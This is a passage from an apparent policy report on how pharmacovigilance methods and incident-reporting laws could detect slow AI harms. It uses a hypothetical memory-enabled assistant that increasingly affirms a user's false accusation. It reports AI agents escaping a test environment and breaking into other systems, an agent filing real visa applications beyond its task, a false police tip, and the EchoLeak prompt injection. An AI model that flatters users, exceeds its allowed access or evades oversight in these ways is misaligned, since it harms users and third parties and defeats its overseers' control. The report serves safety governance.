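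The number of incidents in the news was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per mile seemed to fall, although that decline could be due to chance. Abraham and colleagues conclude that determining a phase in principle "requires a rate, not a count". Without exposure data, they write, the phases describe patterns of reporting rather than risk. For deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the number of people who had starred the software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. That number is a poor measure of how many deepfakes people made.

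They therefore want panels of experts to decide on phases, using the statistics as one source of evidence. This is sensible but limited. In their own example, they could tell from the incident reports when companies had expanded or stopped their self-driving services, but not whether each car had become safer.

For AI assistants, the nearest equivalent of miles would be the number of users, but adjusting for it would not be enough. In the invented example with 30 reports every quarter, the rate per user never changes, so a panel would probably call the problem endemic. The panel would see rapid expansion only if it followed each group of users from the day they started.

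## Judging whether the AI caused the harm

An unusual number of reports gives assessors a reason to investigate. They then judge whether the product caused the harm in each case, which drug regulators call **causality assessment**. They look at when the harm began, what else could explain it and what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug. Stopping a drug to see whether the harm goes away is a **dechallenge**, and giving it again to see whether the harm comes back is a **rechallenge**. Leslie Florence based his suspicion that thalidomide damaged nerves on dechallenge.

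### The Naranjo scale

Naranjo, Busto and colleagues turned this reasoning into ten questions in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981). LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, lists the points for each answer, which are always 0 for "Do not know".

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have earlier reports conclusively described this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
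| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 |
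| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted in a similar way to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

The total runs from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful.

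Suppose a patient starts gambling after taking aripiprazole (+2) and loses the urge after stopping the drug (+1). Earlier reports describe this reaction (+1). If the patient has bipolar disorder, which can itself cause reckless spending, question 5 subtracts one point and the total is 3, or "possible". If a doctor has ruled out every other cause, question 5 adds two points and the total is 6, or "probable".

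A case with no dechallenge, rechallenge, placebo or blood test can score at most 8, so it cannot normally reach "definite". LiverTox mentions an exception. If a reaction is already well known and giving the drug again would be unethical, assessors may answer question 4 as though the reaction had returned, but this doesn't help with a new kind of harm.

### The WHO-UMC categories

The other widely used method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. It has no points. Assessors weigh the whole case and choose the category that fits best:

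| Category | Timing | Other causes | Stopping the drug | Restarting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible response | Harm returns, if a test is necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Reasonable response | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | Not required |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Provide a plausible explanation | Not required | Not required |

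"Certain" also requires the event to be a specific, recognised medical or pharmacological phenomenon. Two further categories cover cases awaiting more information and cases that nobody can assess.

### How often assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 published cases. Pairs of assessors chose the same category for 41 to 57 per cent of cases when they used ordinary definitions of terms such as "definite" and "probable", and for 83 to 92 per cent when they judged the cases again with the scale.

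Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers often report **kappa**, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Naranjo's assessors, it rose from between 0.21 and 0.37 to between 0.69 and 0.86.

Later studies have been less encouraging. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites two that found about the same agreement with the scale as with unscored judgement. One likely reason is that published cases contain more detail than ordinary hospital records. In a study of 225 suspected liver injuries summarised by LiverTox, two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed on only 45 per cent of cases (kappa 0.17). With RUCAM, a scale designed for liver injury, they agreed on 72 per cent (kappa 0.71). This suggests that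 AI harms need their own scale.

However, a more detailed procedure does not guarantee agreement. Researchers in Liverpool rearranged Naranjo's questions into a flowchart, and according to *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors using it on 37 published cases reached a kappa of 0.43. Mouton and colleagues then compared the flowchart with the WHO-UMC categories on 48 South African hospital cases. Two assessors agreed on 71 per cent of cases with the WHO-UMC categories (kappa 0.61) and 46 per cent with the flowchart (kappa 0.27). All four assessors felt the flowchart tended to produce a rating of "probable" for cases they considered "definite".

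The verdict also depends on the method. Earlier work had shown this, so Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, had four judges apply ten methods to the same 44 cases.

Alternative causes are the hardest part to judge, and they produced the most disagreement among Naranjo's assessors. In the South African study, the odds of considering an underlying disease an unlikely cause were five times higher for clinicians than for pharmacists. A psychiatrist and a software engineer could easily disagree in the same way about the man with the AI assistant.

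Agreement also doesn't prove that assessors are right. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that they had no definitive standard for checking their scale, so they used expert opinion. Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues (2018) also used expert opinion in *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm*. Physicians accepted as real 63 per cent of 1,579 suspected reactions in Japanese inpatients, and 94 per cent of those that scored 5 or more. The score therefore predicts what doctors will conclude, but their conclusions may be wrong.

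The best argument for these tools is that they make assessors ask the same questions and show where assessors disagree. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, a review, says they reduce disagreement but cannot accurately measure how likely a causal link is. A score of 6, for example, doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance that the drug was responsible. Mouton and colleagues describe an assessment's result as expressing "the rater's uncertainty" about the evidence.

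### Scoring the man and his assistant

To score the man's case, an assessor first has to decide what the adverse event was. It could be his false belief about his former colleague, which he may have held before he used the assistant, or the letter and the break with his sister, which came afterwards. The table shows how a sceptical and a receptive assessor could score the same facts.

| Question | Sceptical | Receptive | Difficulty |
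|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | +1 | Accounts of chatbots reinforcing delusions may or may not count as conclusive |
| 2. Timing | −1 | +2 | The belief may have come first, but the letter did not |
| 3. Stopping | 0 | 0 | He has not stopped using the assistant |
| 4. Restarting | 0 | 0 | He has not stopped, so he cannot restart |
| 5. Other causes | −1 | 0 | An illness could explain everything, but nobody has examined him |
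| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 | Nobody has tried an equivalent |
| 7. Toxic level | 0 | 0 | A conversation has no blood level |
| 8. Dose | 0 | 0 | Nobody has defined a dose |
| 9. Earlier reactions | 0 | 0 | Nobody knows how he responded to other assistants |
| 10. Objective evidence | 0 | +1 | The letter exists, but no clinician observed the change in him |
| **Total** | **−2** | **4** | |

The sceptical assessor would call the link doubtful, and the receptive one would score it one point below "probable". "Possible" would be defensible under the WHO-UMC system, but it would be better to leave the case unclassified until someone obtained the assistant's records.

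An AI company might want a language model to do this scoring, since it could process many reports. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* tested small models on drug reports. The model that agreed most with human assessors still matched them only 53 to 64 per cent of the time on the questions about timing, alternative causes and objective evidence. Newer models may do better, but those three questions account for all but one point of the difference between the two assessors here.

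Some questions can be adapted to AI. A placebo could be an assistant whose notes had been switched off without the man's knowledge. Dose is harder to define because it could mean hours of use, the number of notes or how strongly the assistant agrees. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials in which researchers adjusted how much an AI sought a relationship with its users. The effects did not rise steadily with the dose, and people resisted an AI that sought a relationship too strongly. Question 8 could therefore miss a harm that is worst at a moderate dose.

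The man's own state makes causation harder to judge, because his growing certainty helped to shape the assistant's later replies, whereas a patient's rash doesn't change what is in the next tablet. He might also have used the assistant more because he was more worried, in which case a link between heavy use and strong suspicion would not show which came first.

### Dechallenge without the notes

A user can do a dechallenge by switching memory off, opening a new account or giving up the assistant. Switching memory off removes the effect of the notes but leaves the same model, with any tendency it had to agree. A new account removes the old history, but the man could rebuild it by explaining his suspicions again. Giving up the assistant also removes any help it gave him with ordinary problems, so an improvement would not show whether the notes had mattered.

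Any of these tests could also fail to help him even if the assistant had caused the harm. A false belief can outlast the conversations that strengthened it, and he might see the assistant's sudden doubts as further evidence that someone was interfering with his accounts. His sister might not forgive him either. An improvement would support a causal link, but a lack of improvement after a few weeks would be only weak evidence against one.

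Rechallenge would mean restoring the notes and seeing whether he got worse. Nobody should do that to a real person who may be delusional.

### Replaying the conversation

Investigators can instead restore the notes to a copy of the assistant and send it the same messages with and without them, much as Jain and colleagues tested advice with and without students' histories. This test isn't possible with drugs, because a doctor cannot return a patient's body to an earlier state and try again.

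A good replay would vary the notes and the man's messages separately. Suppose investigators take one message about the colleague from January and one from August, and pair each with the notes from both months. They generate 100 replies for each combination and count how many treat the accusation as fact. The results here are invented:

| | January notes | August notes |
|---|---|---|
| January message | 5% | 60% |
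| August message | 30% | 90% |

Changing the notes raises agreement by 55 to 60 percentage points, about twice the 25 to 30 points from changing the message. If the investigators had tested only the August message, they would have missed that the assistant now agreed even with the milder version he wrote in January. They could also delete one note at a time to see whether "dislikes having his account questioned" was responsible.

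Repeating each test is essential because a model can give different replies to the same message. With 100 replies for each combination, the 55-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points. With only one reply for each, a comparison using the January message would miss the difference 43 per cent of the time, because the two replies would be of the same kind or would differ in the opposite direction.

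Replay also needs the model the man used. If the provider has updated it, the test shows how the new version responds to the old notes. If the provider has withdrawn it and kept no working copy, the test may be impossible. Even an exact replay would show only that the notes changed the assistant's behaviour, not that the change harmed the man, who might have written the letter anyway with a word processor.

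Replay is still the best new evidence that AI makes available, and a scale for AI harms should score it separately from evidence about the user. One part of the scale could cover whether stored history made the assistant behave worse, and another could cover whether the user's life got worse afterwards and what else might explain that.

### What a report has to preserve

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigating incidents involving AI systems that act on a user's behalf. They sort causes into three kinds, which can combine:

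- system factors, such as training and standing instructions;
- contextual factors, such as the user's request and the information available to the AI;
- cognitive errors, which are observable mistakes in handling information or choosing what to do.

This suits the man's case better than the Naranjo method for patients taking several drugs, in which reviewers usually score each drug separately and blame the one with the highest score. In his case, the assistant may have had a general tendency to agree, stored a note that strengthened that tendency, and then treated his dislike of being questioned as a reason to stop questioning him.

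Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate the need for records. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential information. Public accounts explained what happened, but without the assistant's activity logs and details of its defences, outsiders could not establish exactly why it had followed the instructions.

They recommend that incident reports identify the exact model and system version and include redacted logs. Developers should keep the complete logs, and investigators should be able to request them. For slow drift, the evidence would need to include:

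| Evidence | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and access to a working copy | To replay the conversation on the same model |
| Standing instructions and settings, including randomness | To reproduce the conditions of each reply |
| Dated copies of the user's notes and any retrieved material | To see what the assistant had stored in January, May and August |
| Dated excerpts from early and late conversations | To separate changes in the assistant from changes in the user |
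| A log of provider updates and memory edits | To tell drift from an update, and to spot missing evidence |
| Dates of events in the user's life | To check whether the harm followed the change in replies |

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited initial period and extending it if an investigation needs them. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. If the only records of the man's January conversations had been kept for 30 days, they would have been deleted before the assistant's behaviour looked unusual. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer retention for riskier uses, but nobody could have identified his January conversation as risky from its topic alone.

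Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems AI agents use now may not support tracing and investigation either. A provider could address this by saving a dated copy of a memory note each time the assistant changes it. Notes are much shorter than the conversations they come from, so this would be less intrusive than keeping every chat.

But notes can reveal a lot, and these would also describe his former colleague and his sister. Sidhu and colleagues caution that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when organisations replace names with codes. Removing identities, as aviation schemes do, would not be enough for a record this personal.

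A provider can preserve evidence without anyone reading it. After a credible report, it could seal a copy of the notes for a fixed period and open it only with the man's consent or a court's permission. With his consent, software could also run the replay and give investigators only the percentages. These would reveal much less about him, though investigators would still need some excerpts to check that the software had classified the replies correctly.

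Sealing the notes also creates problems. If the provider told the man about the copy, he might guess that his sister had reported him, but if it kept the copy secret, it would be holding data that he might have tried to delete. A controlling partner could also file a false report to stop someone from erasing their own history. A fairer policy would keep dated notes for every user who has memory switched on, for a period stated in advance, and let users choose a shorter one. Some evidence would still be lost, but whose data the provider kept would no longer depend on a relative's report.

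### Why loneliness needs a comparison group

Even perfect records may not show what caused a common problem such as loneliness. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives or whether something else explained the link.

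All three explanations could fit one lonely user equally well. Under LiverTox's instructions for question 5, something that makes a person more vulnerable does not count as an alternative cause. If loneliness made the man more receptive to an agreeable assistant, the assistant could still have caused the harm. But if he had stopped seeing people before he started using it, loneliness might explain his isolation on its own.

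Group figures can show how much of a common problem a product causes. If AI prevents none of the cases that would otherwise occur, the share of cases among users that it causes is:

(rate with AI − rate without AI) ÷ rate with AI

If 24 per cent of a group of users are lonely, and 20 per cent would be lonely without AI, then AI caused 4 of every 24 cases, or about 17 per cent, but nobody could tell which 4 by interviewing the 24 people. By contrast, McBride's figures for thalidomide were almost 20 per cent against a usual 1.5. By the same formula, the drug caused more than 90 per cent of the cases, so he could reasonably blame it for almost any one of them.

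To find the rate without AI, researchers need otherwise similar people who don't use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) formed two similar groups by randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. This was in effect a dechallenge for a whole group. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

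Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of the spread in people's starting scores. Participants also reported meeting more people in person. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. The study found no significant effect on their emotional state or broader well-being.

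No individual dechallenge could have detected such a small effect, because a good weekend can easily change one person's loneliness by more than that. With hundreds of people in each group, these changes largely cancel out.

The result is not conclusive. A fifth of the participants did not complete the final survey of the two-week period, including 26 per cent of the one-day group and 14 per cent of the 14-day group. However, an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Among those in the 14-day group who completed the survey, 81 per cent had avoided AI throughout. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, which may have influenced their answers.

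Two weeks after people could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely. In a drug trial, this might count against a causal link because the harm had not returned. But people in that group said they were using AI less than the others, so many had not fully gone back to their old habits. Among those who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the difference was not statistically significant.

Taking away the assistant helped people more if they had held a ChatGPT account longer, but the benefit did not depend on how much time they spent using AI each day. A gradual harm might produce this pattern. However, Zhao and colleagues could not randomly assign how long people had already used ChatGPT, and early adopters may differ from later ones. The trial also removed the whole assistant, so it cannot show whether stored memory contributed. Testing that would require randomly assigning people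 to use the same assistant with memory on or off.

Such a trial could show that memory makes people more likely to act on false accusations, but the sister would still not know whether her brother would have sent the letter if the assistant had no memory. A regulator would not have to settle that question to require the provider to change how the assistant uses its notes.

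## What existing AI incident rules and databases would catch

A regulator could order such a change only if it had heard about the problem. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added its own requirement, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. The table shows what would happen if the man's sister tried to report his case in December 2026.

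| Channel | Who can report | The man's case |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | The provider | Not covered, because a general assistant is not high-risk |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | Reportable only if he became seriously ill and the model probably caused it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers and the public | Too minor |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers, from 2027 | Too minor |
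| US federal guidance on AI agents | Developers, voluntarily | Not covered, because the assistant did what he asked |
| Medical device regulators | Anyone | Not covered unless the provider sells the assistant for a medical purpose |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Fits the definition, but would probably need a published account |
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly, because it follows the news | Could fit the definition, but needs news coverage |

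### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident:

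- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" that harms people's shared interests in several countries;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for anything else.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but providers will probably have little to report under it until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and an assistant can accumulate notes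 about a user for years without any change to its design.

The man's assistant would fall outside Article 73 because giving general advice is not a high-risk use. Even if Article 73 did apply, a false accusation and a broken relationship would not be enough to count as serious harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a serious psychological disease as serious harm if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning, and a doctor might diagnose the man with such an illness.

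The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. A provider could argue that an assistant which learned its user's preferences was working as designed. A regulator could reply that the draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example, and that nobody intended the assistant to endorse a false accusation.

The draft accepts indirect causes, such as a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, so the man's decision to send the letter would not rule out the assistant as a cause. But the draft also requires that the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident, and replaying his conversations could not establish that.

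Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for focusing on single systems that fail once. The article is mainly about AI systems that interact, but its point about cumulative effects applies equally to one assistant and one user.

Article 73 protects some evidence by barring a provider, before it informs the authorities, from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This would not stop the assistant from rewriting its notes during ordinary use, which could destroy the same evidence without anyone deciding to.

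A separate EU duty, more relevant to chatbots, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers can follow a voluntary code of practice that commits them to tracking, documenting and correcting such incidents throughout a model's life. But this duty concerns models, and the man's notes belong to the product built around the model. Some companies make both, but a companion app may use another company's model and keep its own notes, which the model's developer never sees.

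The first prominent test of this duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. OpenAI also told the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

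Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) considers the question unresolved, because the attack injured nobody and arguably caused none of the other listed harms. A developer could easily decide that a family estrangement does not qualify when even a break-in at another company is disputed.

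The sister's one other option in the EU is to complain to a national authority that a company has broken the AI Act, which anyone can do. But she would have to identify a breach, and the harm to her brother is not in itself a breach.

### American rules on catastrophes and runaway agents

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

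- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Slow drift could harm thousands of people and still not qualify, because the harm would come from thousands of separate conversations.

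The law would probably not cover the man's case even if he had attacked and injured his former colleague, because an assistant that agrees with its user has not obviously escaped its developer's control. California also allows members of the public to report critical safety incidents, so his sister could submit her account, but officials would have no reason to treat the case as such an incident.

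New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition as California, according to Fischer and Presta, but shorten the deadline to 72 hours. A shorter deadline doesn't help with harms that the definition excludes. Even some alarming events don't qualify. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from a research institute, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold.

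No federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. But in October 2026, a new White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains their new term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

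Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The man's assistant did nothing comparable, because it wrote a letter he had asked for. The agencies also want reports of near misses, but only those that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

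All these arrangements rely heavily on companies to notice a problem and tell someone promptly. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the Australian Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which Anthropic did not detect until late September.

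Both companies could at least find a specific, dated action that had reached someone else's computer. An assistant that gradually stops questioning one user leaves no such trace outside the company. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers use automated classifiers to check for harmful content during conversations, and later review combined logs for problems the first checks missed. In the man's case, a classifier that examined each reply separately might find only sympathetic advice and an ordinary letter of complaint. To detect the change, it would have to compare the replies from January with those from August.

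People still find many problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were failures in running a computer service, which staff and customers can usually notice.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical product

European medical device law is more open to gradual problems. It defines an incident to include a "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device, as well as undesirable side effects and inadequate information from the manufacturer. A therapy chatbot that became less willing to challenge a patient's false beliefs over several months could reasonably count as a deterioration. For AI systems that are medical devices, the AI Act leaves most incidents to device regulators, and its Article 73 covers only breaches of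 fundamental rights.

However, the product has to be a medical device. In Britain, the EU and the United States, this depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer sells it for. Software sold to treat depression would normally qualify, but a general chatbot normally would not, even if many people use it as a therapist. Two people could therefore use different products built on the same model and have almost the same conversation, but a device regulator would have authority over only one of the products.

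In Britain, the sister could fill in a Yellow Card, but the MHRA would probably have to tell her that a general assistant is outside its remit. The scheme does cover medical software and AI, but few people seem likely to use it even for those, since the health professionals in the Woodnewton study did not think of the scheme unprompted.

American device law offers a useful way to deal with products that change. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change to a device. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed a **predetermined change control plan**, in which the manufacturer describes future changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. In its guidance on AI devices, FDA asks manufacturers to state whether a change will be the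 same on every device or differ between sites or patients.

A similar plan for an assistant's memory could allow the assistant to learn to write shorter replies but not to leave out ordinary explanations. If it began leaving them out, the provider would have a malfunction to report even if nobody had been harmed. Testing would be difficult because, while a manufacturer can test an update before releasing it, nobody can test in advance every set of notes that millions of users might produce.

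### Press coverage and court cases

The public databases define incidents much more broadly than the laws do. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The OECD's definition of an incident covers a series of events as well as a single event, and the OECD uses the term "hazard" for events that could cause harm but have not yet done so. The man's case easily fits the AI Incident Database's definition. It would fit the OECD's if his health had suffered, and perhaps even if it had not, since that definition also covers harm to communities and violations of rights.

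The problem with these databases is that they rely heavily on news coverage to find cases. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news sources. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public, and has a leaderboard to encourage more, but news is still its main source.

Journalists usually need an event, a date, someone willing to talk and evidence they can check. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot may provide all four, since the bereaved family may talk and an inquest may produce evidence, but there is much less to report when a man has stopped phoning his sister. An editor may also turn down the tenth story about a harm readers already know about, so coverage can fall while the harm continues.

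A regulator cannot use a database built from news stories to determine which harms are most common. Suppose, hypothetically, that chatbots contribute to 50 deaths and 10,000 family estrangements in one year, and that journalists cover one in five of the deaths and one in 10,000 of the estrangements. The database would then contain ten deaths and one estrangement, so estrangement would look a tenth as common as death when it was 200 times as common.

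Classification can add to the problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, developed one of the sets of categories used by the AI Incident Database. These categories separate tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. If the former colleague lost his job because of the letter, that would be tangible harm. The estrangement and the man's growing certainty would probably both count as intangible, although the trouble began with that certainty.

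Lawsuits can also reveal gradual harms. A legal complaint can describe events over many months, and a court can order a company to hand over conversations and internal records that journalists could not obtain. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) mentions recent lawsuits that allege dangerous chatbot dialogue. But someone has to bring the case, and litigation is slow and expensive, so courts mostly hear about severe harms. A settlement may also keep the evidence private.

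The man does not want to sue, and his sister may have no legal claim. The former colleague is the most likely to go to court, and could sue the man for defamation if the letter had reached an employer or anyone else. The colleague's lawyers might then ask for the conversations in which the man and the assistant prepared the letter. Those records could come out even though the assistant's provider was not a party to the case.

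### How much should companies have to report?

Gailmard and colleagues recommend that governments start by requiring companies to report only severe, clearly defined events, while letting companies and users report less serious harms voluntarily. They argue that broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with inconsistent, low-quality reports. They also point out that regulators have little money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 financial year, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion.

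A rough calculation supports the concern about noise. Suppose a law required providers to report every conversation that a classifier flagged as harmful agreement. If users had a billion conversations a week and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the regulator would receive 100,000 false reports a week. ASRS, with its expert analysts, receives a little over 10,000 reports a month.

A GovAI brief recommends that governments widen their reporting requirements to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Its best evidence is that the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators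 and the companies involved, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. A narrow definition of a reportable incident can miss events that almost everyone would want to investigate.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) proposes extending reporting beyond the companies that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act determines which models to regulate partly by how much computing power went into training them, but Matias and Zhang argue that the risk depends more on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They would collect reports from the whole supply chain, because a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see what others do with the model. They also recommend common standards and cheaper ways to report, since they think the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

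The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Gailmard and colleagues describe their narrow requirement as a starting point and also see near misses as part of a reporting system. For now, the two sides disagree about how much companies should have to disclose before regulators have the staff and standards to handle the information.

Neither approach would help the man much. With a narrow requirement, his case would be left to voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues say that reporting systems can reveal patterns of degradation that appear only through repeated use, and they can if enough people notice. But in the earlier invented example, slow drift harmed 10,000 users and produced about five reports. The provider would have much better evidence in its logs but no duty to examine it.

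Including near misses would not solve this, because someone must recognise the moment when harm almost happened. An agent that nearly escapes a test environment may set off an alarm. No alarm went off in May when the assistant began treating the interference as fact, and the man noticed only that it had become more helpful.

Some of the wider proposals would help once someone had raised a suspicion. Rules on preserving data could save the dated notes that investigators need, and an independent investigator could examine them without relying on the provider's account. Reporting across the supply chain would cover companion apps that build their own memory around another company's model. Considering the context in which people use a system would also make it easier to justify stricter rules for an assistant that people consult about their families and fears than for one that formats spreadsheets.

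But only a serious enough incident triggers an investigation, and most reporting rules apply the test of seriousness to one case at a time. If an assistant led 10,000 users to break off contact with a relative, each case could be too minor to report, and the provider would then report nothing. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to count harm that a single model spreads across many people. The European Commission's draft guidance partly addresses this in a footnote, which says that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale and scope of the harm.

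A mandatory duty could therefore stay narrow and still cover drift if it applied to patterns as well as individual cases. A provider would have to report evidence that its memory feature was making estrangement more common, but not every estrangement. This would avoid most of the noise that worries Gailmard and colleagues. It would also require the provider to look for such evidence. Deadlines like the EU's 15 days begin only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never compared its assistant's early and late replies might never have to report anything.

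## A reporting design that could catch slow drift

A legal duty to look for slow harm would achieve little unless companies and regulators knew how to detect it. Drug regulators supplement spontaneous reports with active surveillance, in which researchers collect safety data on a schedule or from a defined group, whether or not anyone has complained. Several of their methods could be adapted to AI products.

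### A side effect that patients could not see

Vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug that went on sale in the UK in 1989, can narrow a patient's field of vision from the edges inwards, usually permanently. Central vision normally stays sharp, so most affected patients notice nothing. According to the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *The Ocular Side-Effects of Vigabatrin (Sabril)* (2008), some patients who had trouble finding their way around blamed clumsiness or drowsiness. Reports of visual field loss arrived from the start, but British regulators did not restrict the drug until 1999, two years after doctors described three severe cases.

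Researchers in the UK also followed vigabatrin through **prescription-event monitoring**. In this method, researchers identify patients from the first prescriptions that pharmacies dispense and send each patient's GP a questionnaire. The GP lists what has happened to the patient since, whether or not they suspect the drug caused it. Because the researchers know how many patients they are following, they can calculate a rate. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* (Torre, Cary and colleagues, 2019), a review, reports a median of 10,479 patients in such studies.

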